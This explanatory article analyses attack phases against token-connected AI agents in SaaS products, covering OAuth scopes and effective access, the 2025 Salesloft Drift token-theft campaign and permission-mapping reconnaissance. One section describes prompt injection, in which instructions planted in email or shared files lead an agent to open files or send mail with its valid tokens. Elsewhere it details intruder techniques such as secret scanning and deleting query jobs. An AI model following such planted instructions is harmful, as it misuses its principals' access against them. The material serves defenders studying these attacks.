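# The phases of attacks on AI agents connected to SaaS: reconnaissance, exploitation, persistence and expansion through access tokens

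## What are a kill chain and a token-connected AI agent?

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet, such as Salesforce, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Each customer organisation has its own separate area inside the product, called a tenant. Other programs, now including AI agents, can read and change a tenant's data if its users or administrators let them. A SaaS-connected agent does work inside these products, such as answering mail or updating customer records. It gets in with access tokens, which are strings of characters that the product accepts in place of a password.

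An attacker who steals such a token or steers the agent that holds it gets the agent's access. Security teams often describe attacks as a series of phases. The best-known series is the intrusion kill chain of 2011, which describes break-ins to computers on a company's own network. Attacks on agents include some of its phases and skip others.

### The intrusion kill chain

"Kill chain" is a military term. United States targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied the idea to computer networks. The three worked at Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, and wrote about well-funded groups that returned to the same targets for years to steal economic or military secrets.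 Patching and antivirus software did little against intruders who used previously unknown exploits, and incident response usually began only after they were inside.

Their model has seven phases:

| Phase | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Researches and picks targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings |
| 2. Weaponization | Packs an exploit (code that abuses a software flaw) and a remote-access program into a file such as a PDF |
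| 3. Delivery | Gets the file to the target, typically by email attachment, website or USB stick |
| 4. Exploitation | Sets off the code, through a software flaw or by fooling a user |
| 5. Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine, so that access lasts |
| 6. Command and control | Opens a channel from the machine to an outside server and operates the machine by hand |
| 7. Actions on objectives | Takes, alters or destroys data, or uses the machine to reach others |

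The attacker has to get through all seven phases, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. They concluded that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

Attackers reuse tools and servers because new ones cost money, so defenders can use what they learn from one failed attempt to stop the next. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine what they caught and find a previously unknown exploit. In March the group sends the same exploit in new packaging from new servers. This gets past the December defences against packaging and delivery, but a mitigation at another phase stops the attempt. By June the defenders have defences ready at every phase from weaponization to command and control. A defender who catches an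 intrusion late should therefore work backwards through the earlier phases, all of which must have succeeded, and prepare defences for them.

All this depends on the attacker needing every phase. Hutchins and colleagues build that assumption into their definition of an intrusion, in which the aggressor develops a payload to breach a trusted boundary and then establishes a presence inside. But an attacker with a valid token for a SaaS product may not need a payload, because the product is already on the internet and will accept the token from anywhere unless the tenant restricts where calls may come from.

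### One OAuth grant, step by step

The token comes from OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), also known as RFC 6749, lists the problems with the older practice of sharing the password. Applications had to store it, often in readable form, and got far more access than they needed. Users could not cut off one application without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one application exposed the password and everything it protected.

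A hypothetical example shows what replaced this. Ruth is an account manager at a company that sells industrial pumps. Her employer has bought a sales assistant, an AI agent that a small vendor hosts on its own servers. The company wants the agent connected to Ruth's mailbox, its file store and its customer database, and Ruth starts with the mailbox.

1. She clicks a button to connect her mail. The assistant's software sends her browser to the mail provider's sign-in service, along with the assistant's identifier, a return address and a list of the permissions it wants.
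2. Ruth signs in there, with her password and whatever second check her employer demands. A consent screen tells her what the assistant is asking for.
3. She approves. The sign-in service sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code, which works once and soon expires. Hardt recommends ten minutes at most.
4. The assistant's server sends the code straight to the sign-in service, bypassing the browser, and proves its own identity with a secret that it set up when the vendor registered the application.
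5. The sign-in service checks the code and the secret and returns an access token. It usually adds a refresh token.
6. To fetch Ruth's mail, the assistant calls the mail provider's programming interface and attaches the access token to the request. The interface checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and returns the messages.
7. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the sign-in service and gets a new access token. Ruth does not have to be there.

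In Hardt's vocabulary, Ruth is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, the sign-in service is the authorization server, and the mail interface is the resource server. The record of her approval is the OAuth grant.

Ruth needs her password and second check only at step 2. After that, the assistant uses the tokens, so it can prepare her briefings at five in the morning without her. Anyone who copies the tokens can also use them without her password or second check. Another variant, which Hardt calls client credentials, has no consent screen. The application presents its own secret and receives a token for itself, under an arrangement that an administrator made beforehand.

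### What a token permits, and where it sits

The permissions on Ruth's consent screen are called scopes. Each scope is a short string, such as one for reading mail or one for sending it, and each authorization server defines its own. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012) notes that scopes have no central registry and that the strings are meant for programs to read, not people. A scope called "read" may therefore cover one folder in one product and the whole account in another, so Ruth has to rely on the provider's description. The authorization server may also grant less access than the application requested.

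Scopes set only an outer limit. What a token can really reach, its effective access, depends also on the rights of the account it acts for and on the tenant's own restrictions. Suppose the sales assistant ends up with these three grants:

| Product | Account the token acts for | Scopes | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Ruth's | Read and send mail | All her mail, past and present, and messages to anyone in her name |
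| File store | Ruth's | Read all files | Every file she can open, including company-wide folders she has never looked at, except those marked confidential, which the tenant closes to outside applications |
| Customer database | A service account that an administrator created | Read and edit records | Every customer of the company, although Ruth herself can see only her own region |

In the last row, the assistant can read customer records that Ruth cannot, because it uses a single account that the administrator created so it would work for the whole sales team.

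Access tokens are usually bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. They therefore recommend encrypting every connection, keeping tokens out of web addresses (which end up in browser histories and server logs), and issuing tokens that last an hour or less.

Encrypting the connection keeps an eavesdropper from intercepting a token in transit, but it doesn't stop a thief from reading the token from storage. To limit the misuse of stolen tokens, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends tokens that work only for a sender who can also prove they know a secret. It also recommends giving each token only the privileges its job requires and restricting it to one resource server, or at most a few. All three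 recommendations are worded as "should", which in internet standards leaves implementers room to decline, and the document acknowledges that not every existing system is compatible with its new requirements.

So it matters where the tokens are stored. Hardt distinguishes applications that run on a web server, in a browser and on the user's own device. Browser and device applications keep tokens on the user's device, while a web-server application keeps them on the server, where the user can't see them, along with the secret from step 4. Ruth's assistant is a web-server application, so its vendor is a token holder and stores her tokens next to those of every other customer. Hardt's rules give refresh tokens some extra protection, because the authorization server accepts one only from the application it was issued to. A thief therefore also needs the application's secret, but an intruder on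 the vendor's server may find both.

OAuth has fixed part of the problem Hardt described. A break-in at the vendor no longer reveals Ruth's password, and she or her employer can revoke the assistant's access without affecting any other application. But the vendor still stores the token that gives the assistant access to her account, and an attacker who breaks in can steal it.

### What an agent adds

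Many ordinary programs hold OAuth tokens. A program that copies new contacts from a mailbox into a customer database every night needs two, and its programmers decided in advance which calls it would make. In a token-connected AI agent, a language model chooses the calls during the task.

Say Ruth asks the assistant to prepare her for a meeting with a customer. The software around the model gives it her request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, perhaps a mailbox search for the customer's name. The software attaches the mailbox token, sends the call, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model may then open a contract in the file store and look up the customer's orders, continuing until it has enough for a briefing. The model never needs to see a token. An attacker can therefore attack the software and copy the token, or manipulate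 the text the model reads so that the software uses the token for them.

The second route exists because some of that text comes from strangers. Anybody can send Ruth an email, a customer can put a document in a shared folder, and a web form may write straight into the customer database. A language model receives its user's request and the material it has looked up as one run of text, and it does not reliably distinguish them. If an email contains instructions, the model may follow them as if Ruth had given them, which is called prompt injection. In an ordinary program, an odd email can usually do no worse than end up in the wrong field, but in the sales assistant it could influence which files the agent opens and whom it writes to. Each of those calls would carry a valid token.

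Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic donated to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools, such as searching a mailbox. The current access rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), are OAuth with some additions. The agent's software first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call with a response that gives the location of the authorization server and, ideally, the scopes to request. The rest of the grant works much as it did for Ruth's mailbox, except that the software must also name the MCP server the token is for.

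That server must then reject any token that was not issued for it. It also must not pass the agent's token to another service. If it needs to call one, it must use a separate token for that service. Using separate tokens limits what a thief can do with any one of them, but it also means that a chain of services holds tokens at several points. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) require both agent and server to store tokens securely, because anyone who obtains a token from the agent's side, or from a server's cache or logs, can send requests that "appear legitimate to resource servers".

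These rules apply to implementations that support authorization, which the protocol leaves optional, and they have changed often. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers built to earlier versions may not follow the current ones. Meanwhile, the research firm Gartner expects 40% of enterprise applications to include task-specific agents by the end of 2026.

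Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that traditional OAuth deployments often assume a fairly short interaction between a user and an application, whereas an agent may work across several systems, continue long after the user's first request and need more privileges as it goes. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, when an agent lacks a scope, its software requests that scope together with those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but over months it can leave the agent with every permission that any of its tasks ever required. Background access of this sort already existed in enterprise systems, as Tabata notes, but agents make it more common.

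Ruth may not see a consent screen. Since June 2026, a stable extension to the protocol has let an organisation approve connections centrally, so that employees find their tools connected when they first log in. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid repeated consent prompts. An administrator makes the decision and can apply one policy to everybody, so a mistake in that policy also affects everybody. The standards are still changing. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September at which the OAuth working group examined whether its old assumptions hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. The proposals before the group are at different stages, and discussing them there does not make them standards.

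A company can give an agent less access than Ruth's employer gave the sales assistant. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes a design in which the agent searches documents with the employee's own rights and holds no mail token. It can only propose a message, which a separate program sends once the employee approves it. An agent following planted instructions could not then send mail directly, and it could not open documents closed to the employee as long as the document server enforces its access rules. Stevens notes that whoever controls the separate program can still act as any recently active employee. The sales assistant, by contrast, reads strangers' mail, can send mail itself and can look up every customer the company has.

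### Four phases

For attacks on agents like this one, four phases are enough.

Reconnaissance is finding targets and learning what they contain and permit. An attacker may do this before gaining any access, by working out which companies use the vendor's assistant, for example, or afterward, by trying a stolen token to see which records it opens.

Exploitation is the step where the attacker first gains use of a token or the agent that holds it. The attacker could do this by copying Ruth's tokens from the vendor's server or by sending an email that gets the assistant to search her files.

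Persistence is anything that lets the attacker's access or instructions outlast that first use. A stolen refresh token can provide persistence with no further effort by the attacker.

In the expansion phase, the attacker moves from the first account or system to others. If Ruth's mailbox contains a password for a supplier's ordering system, the attacker can use it to log in there.

The phase names are close to the classic ones, and Schnackenburg, in *The SaaS Cybersecurity Kill Chain*, likewise finds that most of the phases still apply to SaaS, though what happens in them changes. The order is much looser than in the 2011 chain. A thief who copies the customer database in the first hour and leaves has skipped persistence and expansion. One who finds the supplier's password starts again with reconnaissance, in another company's system. Hutchins and colleagues put data theft at the very end,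 but here it has no fixed place, because the first call with a working token may already return what the attacker came for.

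## What happened, phase by phase, in the Salesloft Drift attack of 2025?

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk with visitors. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, acquired it in 2024. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce tenants to keep track of the people it talked to, and some connected it to their email. Like the vendor of Ruth's sales assistant, Salesloft held a token for each connection.

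In August 2025 an intruder used those tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce tenants, probably hundreds of them. No published account suggests that anyone tricked the chat agent. The intruder took the tokens from Salesloft and called Salesforce directly, which would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary program. Salesloft, Google's investigators and several victims have described what they found, and one victim, Cloudflare, published its log times to the second.

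### Inside Salesloft, from March 2025

Salesloft posted the main findings on its *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices. They come from Mandiant, a Google-owned incident response firm that Salesloft hired in late August. From March through June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and building code. The intruder downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. During the same months, the intruder explored the systems behind both the Salesloft and Drift applications, although Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Salesloft did not say when this happened, and its findings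 include no events dated between the end of June and 8 August, when the thefts from customers began.

The phase labels depend on whose system they describe. For Salesloft, the entry to GitHub was exploitation. The guest user looks like persistence, since a second account can keep working after the owner closes the first way in. The workflows may also be persistence, but Salesloft never said what they did. Moving from GitHub to AWS was expansion. For a customer, most of this was preparation on somebody else's machines, and exploitation came when the intruder copied that customer's token from AWS, which the customer could not have seen.

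The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes unusual changes to AWS access keys, which it interprets as attempts to keep control of the compromised accounts. This may be another case of persistence, but Salesloft does not mention the changes in its published findings.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* lists what Salesloft's first full account, on 6 September, left out, including how the intruder got into GitHub, how the intruder reached AWS, and why the tokens were there. Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of 30 September, fills in some of these gaps. It dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. The intruder used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, which stand in for a programmer's password, to look around and list secrets. The intruder also took code and the secrets in environment variables, the settings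 a program reads from the system it runs on. Some of the intruder's calls came through Tor, a network that hides a caller's address.

The attackers may have used one of those secrets to get into AWS. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a pattern in 2025 cases where attackers obtained a personal access token, ran automated scanners over the code it gave them access to, and used what they found to enter the company's cloud servers. In some cases they found customers' refresh tokens there. Mandiant names no victims, but the pattern closely matches what Salesloft disclosed.

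Salesloft has still not explained how the intruder got the first personal access token or which credential gave access to AWS. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), which reconstructs the path from GitHub through AWS to Salesforce, also acknowledges gaps in the public account. How one intruder could read so many tokens seems more important than why they were in AWS, since a hosted agent's tokens are stored on its vendor's servers in any case.

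According to TechRadar, the attackers say they found the Drift tokens in Salesloft's source code by scanning it with TruffleHog, a free program that searches for passwords and keys. Salesloft says the tokens came from AWS. Mandiant examined the systems directly, so its findings deserve more weight, but in both accounts the intruder started with the code repositories.

### The thefts of 8 to 18 August

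Google's threat analysts track the intruder as UNC6395 ("UNC" is short for "uncategorized"). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the stolen tokens on Salesforce tenants from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August.

A published sample of the intruder's queries includes four that counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in the tenant. Another query fetched the names and contact details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently. Another fetched support cases, up to 10,000 at a time. Counting the records is reconnaissance, because the totals show how large an export would be. Exporting them is data theft, which isn't one of the four phases.

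After exporting the data, the intruder searched it for more credentials, including AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. Victims can't observe a search on the intruder's own machines, but some of the searching apparently took place inside their tenants, since Salesloft published a sample query that it describes as mining support cases for known patterns of secrets.

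This search is hard to assign to one phase. It was reconnaissance for the next attack, and it would lead to expansion only if the intruder used a credential to enter another system. The published accounts establish that the intruder looked for such credentials, but they contain much less information about whether any of them worked.

The intruder also deleted query jobs, which are Salesforce's records of the requests. But the logs remained, and Larsen and colleagues told customers to check them for evidence of exposure.

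On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift Email, a separate feature, to read mail in what Google calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only mailboxes whose owners had connected them to Drift were exposed. This was a second case of exploitation from the same store of tokens, not expansion from Salesforce into mail, because the intruder already had separate tokens for the mailboxes. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed mailbox and no effect on its Salesforce tenant. It had received no notification and investigated only because it knew it used Drift.

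Google confirmed the mailbox thefts on 28 August. Until then, Salesloft had said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google now advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The main route was closed by then, because Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application on 20 August. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that this ended the intruder's access to Salesforce through the app. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens separately. Some customers had connected other products with API keys, long-lived credentials that they managed themselves, so Salesloft had to ask them to revoke those keys. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, the last day of the intrusion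 in Mandiant's timeline, and brought it back on 16 September. Intruders reached Salesforce tenants again that November through tokens held by another vendor, Gainsight.

Nobody has published a firm count of victims. Google estimated that the campaign may have hit more than 700 companies, according to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September. Salesloft's account of the attack gave no figure, as SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* notes. The true number probably lies between the two figures, because Google's covers companies that might have lost data and the 22 are those that had come forward. Many of the known victims are security firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Tenable. Okta,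 which sells login and access management, found that someone had tried and failed to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce tenant.

### One victim: Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It used Drift to let visitors to its site contact it, and Salesforce to handle customer support. Cloudflare (2025) published a full timeline on 2 September and called the intruder GRUB1. The labels below follow the four phases, so they sometimes differ from Cloudflare's headings.

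| Time in August (UTC) | What the intruder did | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare API token that belonged to one of Cloudflare's customers; the test failed | Reconnaissance or attempted expansion (poor fit) |
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant with the stolen Drift credential and, one second later, listed the types of record there | Exploitation, then reconnaissance |
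| 13th, 19:33 | Logged in again, looked up how support cases are structured and retrieved a large batch of case data | Reconnaissance and data theft (poor fit) |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, checked that this was a live system and looked up its limits on requests | Reconnaissance |
| 16th, 19:26 | Logged in and counted the support cases | Reconnaissance |
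| 17th, 11:11 | Logged in from a different hosting provider, counted the cases again and exported their text | Data theft (no phase) |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the export job | Hiding traces (no phase) |

On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant, the intruder tested a Cloudflare customer's token. Cloudflare calls this the first sign of reconnaissance. It doesn't know where the token came from but suggests another Drift victim as a possible source. The request carried the name of TruffleHog, a tool that can test the keys it finds, so the intruder may have been scanning data stolen from another company and testing any keys in it. In that case, the test was an attempt at expansion from that company, and it appeared in Cloudflare's logs before Cloudflare itself had lost anything.

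Cloudflare labels 13 August "Expanding reconnaissance", but reports under that heading that the intruder stole customer data from the support cases. One of the queries returned what Cloudflare describes as one of the earliest and larger data responses. Theft had therefore begun four days before the main export, and an investigator who looked only for the export job would have dated its start too late.

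Cloudflare thinks the intruder looked up the request limits to avoid detection. That's plausible, but anyone planning a large export would want the same information to keep the job from failing. After the last query on the 14th, the intruder did nothing visible for more than two days.

After four and a half days inside the tenant's data, the intruder logged in and ran the main export, which took three minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder deleted the job 24 seconds after it finished, less than five minutes after logging in. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from the remaining logs.

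No row is labelled persistence because the intruder needed only the stolen credential to keep access. Cloudflare describes no new account or backdoor in its tenant. The credential worked on 12, 13, 16 and 17 August, so either it lasted for several days or the intruder could renew it, but Cloudflare doesn't say which. That access would have ended on 20 August, when Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce.

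Cloudflare didn't know that the revocation concerned it until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export and almost eleven after the first login. Cloudflare then disabled the Drift integration and disconnected every other outside application from Salesforce. On 25 August it widened the investigation, removed all Salesloft software and began searching the stolen text for credentials. It told affected customers on 2 September.

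The intruder stole the text of Cloudflare's support cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but people sometimes paste them in. The company found 104 of its own API tokens in the text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. It also found no compromise of its services or infrastructure, so there was no confirmed expansion from its tenant. Still, the Drift credential let the intruder collect tokens for systems that Drift had no connection to. Cloudflare warned customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case, including tokens for other companies' services, as compromised.

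### What the attackers claimed

The intruder Google calls UNC6395 and the one Cloudflare calls GRUB1 appear to be the same, though it is less clear who was behind the attack. Both IP addresses in Cloudflare's timeline are also in Google's list of addresses from the campaign, and Cloudflare found that Google's description matched what it had seen.

In September 2025 the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen more than 1.5 billion records from 760 companies in the Drift attacks, according to a report by the journalist Lawrence Abrams cited in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025). Neither Salesloft nor Google has confirmed that total in its published findings. The number of companies is believable because it is close to Google's estimate of more than 700, but that estimate doesn't verify it, since Google was counting companies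 that might have been attacked. The number of records is a poor guide to the harm, because one record could be a business phone number and another could be a support case containing a working password.

The Drift thefts are also easy to confuse with another campaign against Salesforce customers, by a group the FBI calls UNC6040 and treats as separate from UNC6395. Since October 2024, UNC6040 has telephoned employees while posing as IT support and persuaded them to give up their login details or approve a malicious application. Some of its victims later received extortion emails in the name of ShinyHunters. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in October that the group behind the phone calls had taken more than a billion records and opened a website threatening to publish stolen data. The ShinyHunters name is therefore attached to both campaigns, each with a total of a billion records or more.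 Google told The Record that it didn't have enough evidence to say whether the campaigns were connected.

In its 2025 account, Cloudflare called the intruder, GRUB1, an advanced threat actor, but Cloudflare (2026), its annual threat report, cites the campaign as evidence that "unsophisticated, individual actors" can now carry out damaging breaches. According to the report, the intruder used generative AI to find the most valuable database tables in Salesforce just before breaking into live tenants. Cloudflare doesn't explain in its discussion of the campaign how it observed this or which tenants were involved. The 2025 timeline could support either view. The intruder moved to a different server for the export, which looks careful, but also listed the same record types twice and deleted a job without removing the logs that revealed it.

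*Cyber Threat Landscape*, Voci's slide presentation for Cloudflare from early 2026, describes GRUB1 as based in Russia, with an unknown but possibly financial motive. The slides give no evidence for the location. They also count roughly 100 affected organisations and state that the stolen customer records contained no tokens, although Cloudflare had found 104.

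## How do attackers find targets and map what a token can reach?

Attackers do reconnaissance both before and after they get a token. Beforehand, they work mostly on public websites to find out which vendors hold many customers' tokens and who those customers are. Afterwards, they work inside the victim's tenant to find out which data the token opens and what they can do with it.

### Before access: who holds the tokens?

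A vendor that stores tokens for hundreds of tenants is a better target than any one of those tenants, as the Drift thefts showed. Platforms for building agents concentrate tokens further. A 2025 presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, describes "token managers" that these platforms run to handle OAuth for outside developers. This reduces the mistakes developers might make handling OAuth themselves, but it puts the tokens of many agents in one place.

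Vendors are easy to find because they advertise in app stores, where a listing names the publisher, describes the product and often gives the number of installs. Offroad, an identity security company, audited 2,890 public listings on the Google Workspace and GitHub marketplaces. The listings had at least 4.39 billion installs in total, according to Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*. The counts are rounded and measure installs rather than organisations, but anyone can use them to see which publishers hold many grants. AI products have catalogues too. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) counts 856 third-party connectors in ChatGPT's catalogue, along with 32 of OpenAI's own, 29 of which use OAuth.

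Attackers can often learn just as easily which organisations use a product. Vendors publish customer stories, job advertisements mention the software new staff will use, and every visitor to a website can see its chat agent. Companies have good reasons to publish this information, so they can't realistically hide it.

Permissions are less visible. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected details of more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They had to install some apps in a test tenant to see which permissions each requested. Anyone with a tenant can do the same, so the missing lists are probably as much trouble for an administrator comparing products as for an attacker.

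Attackers can also find some MCP servers directly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines that index internet-connected machines. It found 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers in its sample were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which an attacker could have accessed without a token. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The search covered only servers visible from the public internet, so the 40.55% may not hold for servers that companies run behind their own access controls.

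Some of these servers hold tokens themselves. Of the 119 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 connected to other services on the user's behalf.

### After access: three limits on a token

An attacker who has just copied a token may not know whether it still works or what it can reach, and has to map its effective access to find out. Attackers with many old tokens may test them in bulk.

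Each possible use of a token can be written as a pair, an action and the thing acted on, such as "read this file" or "delete that message". Let *S* be the set of pairs that the scopes permit, *A* the set that the account has the right to perform, and *T* the set that the tenant allows for this application. The effective access *E* consists of the pairs that are in all three sets:

*E* = *S* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

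A token can't reach a pair that is missing from any one set, even if the other two include it. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* also describes the first two limits this way, as the "least privileged intersection" of what the app has permission to do and what the signed-in user may do. Microsoft gives the example of a user, Tom, who grants an application the Files.Read.All permission. Despite its name, the permission lets the application read only the files that Tom can already open, because he owns them, someone shared them with him or his role covers them.

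Administrators set the third limit. In Google Workspace, for example, they can mark an outside application as Trusted, Limited, Specific Google data or Blocked, according to GAT Labs' *OAuth App Security*.

Tom's token acts for a user, while other tokens act for the application itself. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents, which may receive authority from a user or have their own identity. Microsoft calls the two kinds delegated permissions and application permissions. An application permission works without a signed-in user, so no employee's rights make *A* smaller. The application can then reach any data the permission covers, according to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, which is why employees can't normally approve application permissions on their own.

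A permission's name doesn't show whether it is a delegated or an application permission. Microsoft lists AccessReview.Read.All in both forms. The delegated form covers the access reviews that the signed-in user can see, while the application form covers the whole organisation's. Longo and colleagues found a more worrying case in Vacation Tracker, an app for managing time off. It requested read and write access to calendars as an application permission, so it could change any employee's calendar. The delegated form would have limited it to calendars that the consenting employee could change.

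Microsoft also has a much narrower kind, called resource-specific consent, which lets the owner of a team in Microsoft Teams give an app access to that team alone. A service account like the one for Ruth's customer database is at the other extreme. Its token acts for an account, as Tom's does, but if an administrator gives that account every right, *A* excludes nothing.

An agent often has several tokens, and an attacker who steers the agent can use them all, so the agent's reach is the combined effective access of every token. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns of this when an agent loads several tools with overlapping permissions. It also gives the example of a Salesforce tool that can fetch any record even though its job requires only sales opportunities.

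### An example with 200,000 files

Suppose Ruth's employer stores 200,000 files and Ruth can open 40,000 of them. The tenant closes 5,000 confidential files to outside applications, and Ruth can open 1,000 of these. The company could connect the sales assistant in three ways.

With a narrow scope, the assistant may read and edit only 12 files that Ruth picks, none of them confidential. Three are price lists that Ruth can view but not change. With a broad scope, the assistant may read every file that Ruth can open but edit none. In the third arrangement, an administrator creates a service account with rights to the whole store and grants the assistant a scope to read and edit everything.

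| Connection | Files the scope covers | Files the account can open | Files the assistant can read | Files it can edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, acting for Ruth | 12 | 40,000 | 12 | 9 |
| Broad read-only scope, acting for Ruth | 200,000 | 40,000 | 39,000 | 0 |
| Broad scope, administrator-level service account | 200,000 | 200,000 | 195,000 | 195,000 |

A thief with the second token can read 3,250 times as many files as a thief with the first, and a thief with the third can read five times as many as a thief with the second. The assistant might be able to prepare the same briefing with any of the three, if the 12 files covered by the first token are the right ones.

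The main limit on what the token can reach is different in each row. The first token's scope restricts it to 12 files. Ruth's own rights limit the second, so it would reach fewer files if her employer removed her from folders she never uses. That change wouldn't affect the third token, which is restricted only by the rule on confidential files.

A thief can alter nine files with the narrow grant and none with the read-only grant, so the narrow grant isn't smaller in every respect. The number of files is also only a rough guide to harm, because one of the 12 might contain a password.

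Google offers one Drive scope that covers only the specific files a person uses with an app, and another that lets the app see, edit, create and delete all of the user's files. In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google tells developers not to request the broader scope if their features only handle specific files.

An attacker with a stolen token can fill in part of Ruth's table from public documentation. Google and Microsoft publish which calls each scope authorises, so an attacker who knows the token's scopes can look up *S*. Ruth's rights and the tenant's rules are internal, so an outsider has to infer them from which calls succeed and what they return. The record counts in the Drift case served this purpose.

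### How much access do applications have beyond what they need?

*OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) examined 62 popular and obscure apps from every category of the Google Workspace Marketplace, adding apps until ten in a row introduced no new type of data. The researchers installed each app to see what data it requested, then inferred from its description what it needed. Two of them labelled the apps separately and settled disagreements. By this measure, 50 of the 62 apps (81%) requested more data than they needed. The sample is small and not random, and a description may leave out a feature that needs the data.

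Li and colleagues also found that seven apps needed data only at installation, 36 when the user did something and 19 on a schedule. A conventional grant lets the developer fetch data at any time, which few of the apps they examined required, and anyone who steals the token can do the same.

Offroad, which has a commercial interest in the problem, found a much lower rate in its audit, where 677 of the 2,890 listings (23%) requested at least one permission beyond the app's stated function. The difference from 81% is probably mostly due to the standards used. Li and colleagues compared each request with the exact data an app needed, such as the receipts in a mailbox, and very few apps could pass that test when the only available scope covers all mail.

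The two studies also differ somewhat on the cause. Li and colleagues mainly blame providers for offering only coarse scopes. Offroad's technology chief, Philip Shteyn, told Help Net Security that in many Google Workspace cases a narrower scope exists and the app doesn't use it. Both can be right, since Google has a per-file scope for Drive but, according to the audit, no scope that allows editing a spreadsheet without also allowing its deletion. In about 90% of the flagged Workspace cases, the app had access to the right kind of data but too much of it. One app with more than 3.8 million installs saves files from web addresses to Drive, but it could see, edit and delete everything in a user's Drive.

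Microsoft is gradually making its permissions more fine-grained, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), but somebody in each organisation has to notice the new permissions and work out where to use them.

For Microsoft 365, Longo and colleagues sorted their 1,069 apps into 24 topics by description and used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three flagged the same 139 apps (13%). An app can be flagged for asking for too little, and an excess that is common within a topic goes unflagged, so the 13% does not measure how many apps ask for too much. For example, two notification apps that asked to read Teams conversations counted as normal because many other apps in their topic asked for the same. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps by hand and report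 that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify. Their written assessments of the eight apps support only four, since they call one of the others under-privileged and find the permissions of the remaining three appropriate or defensible.

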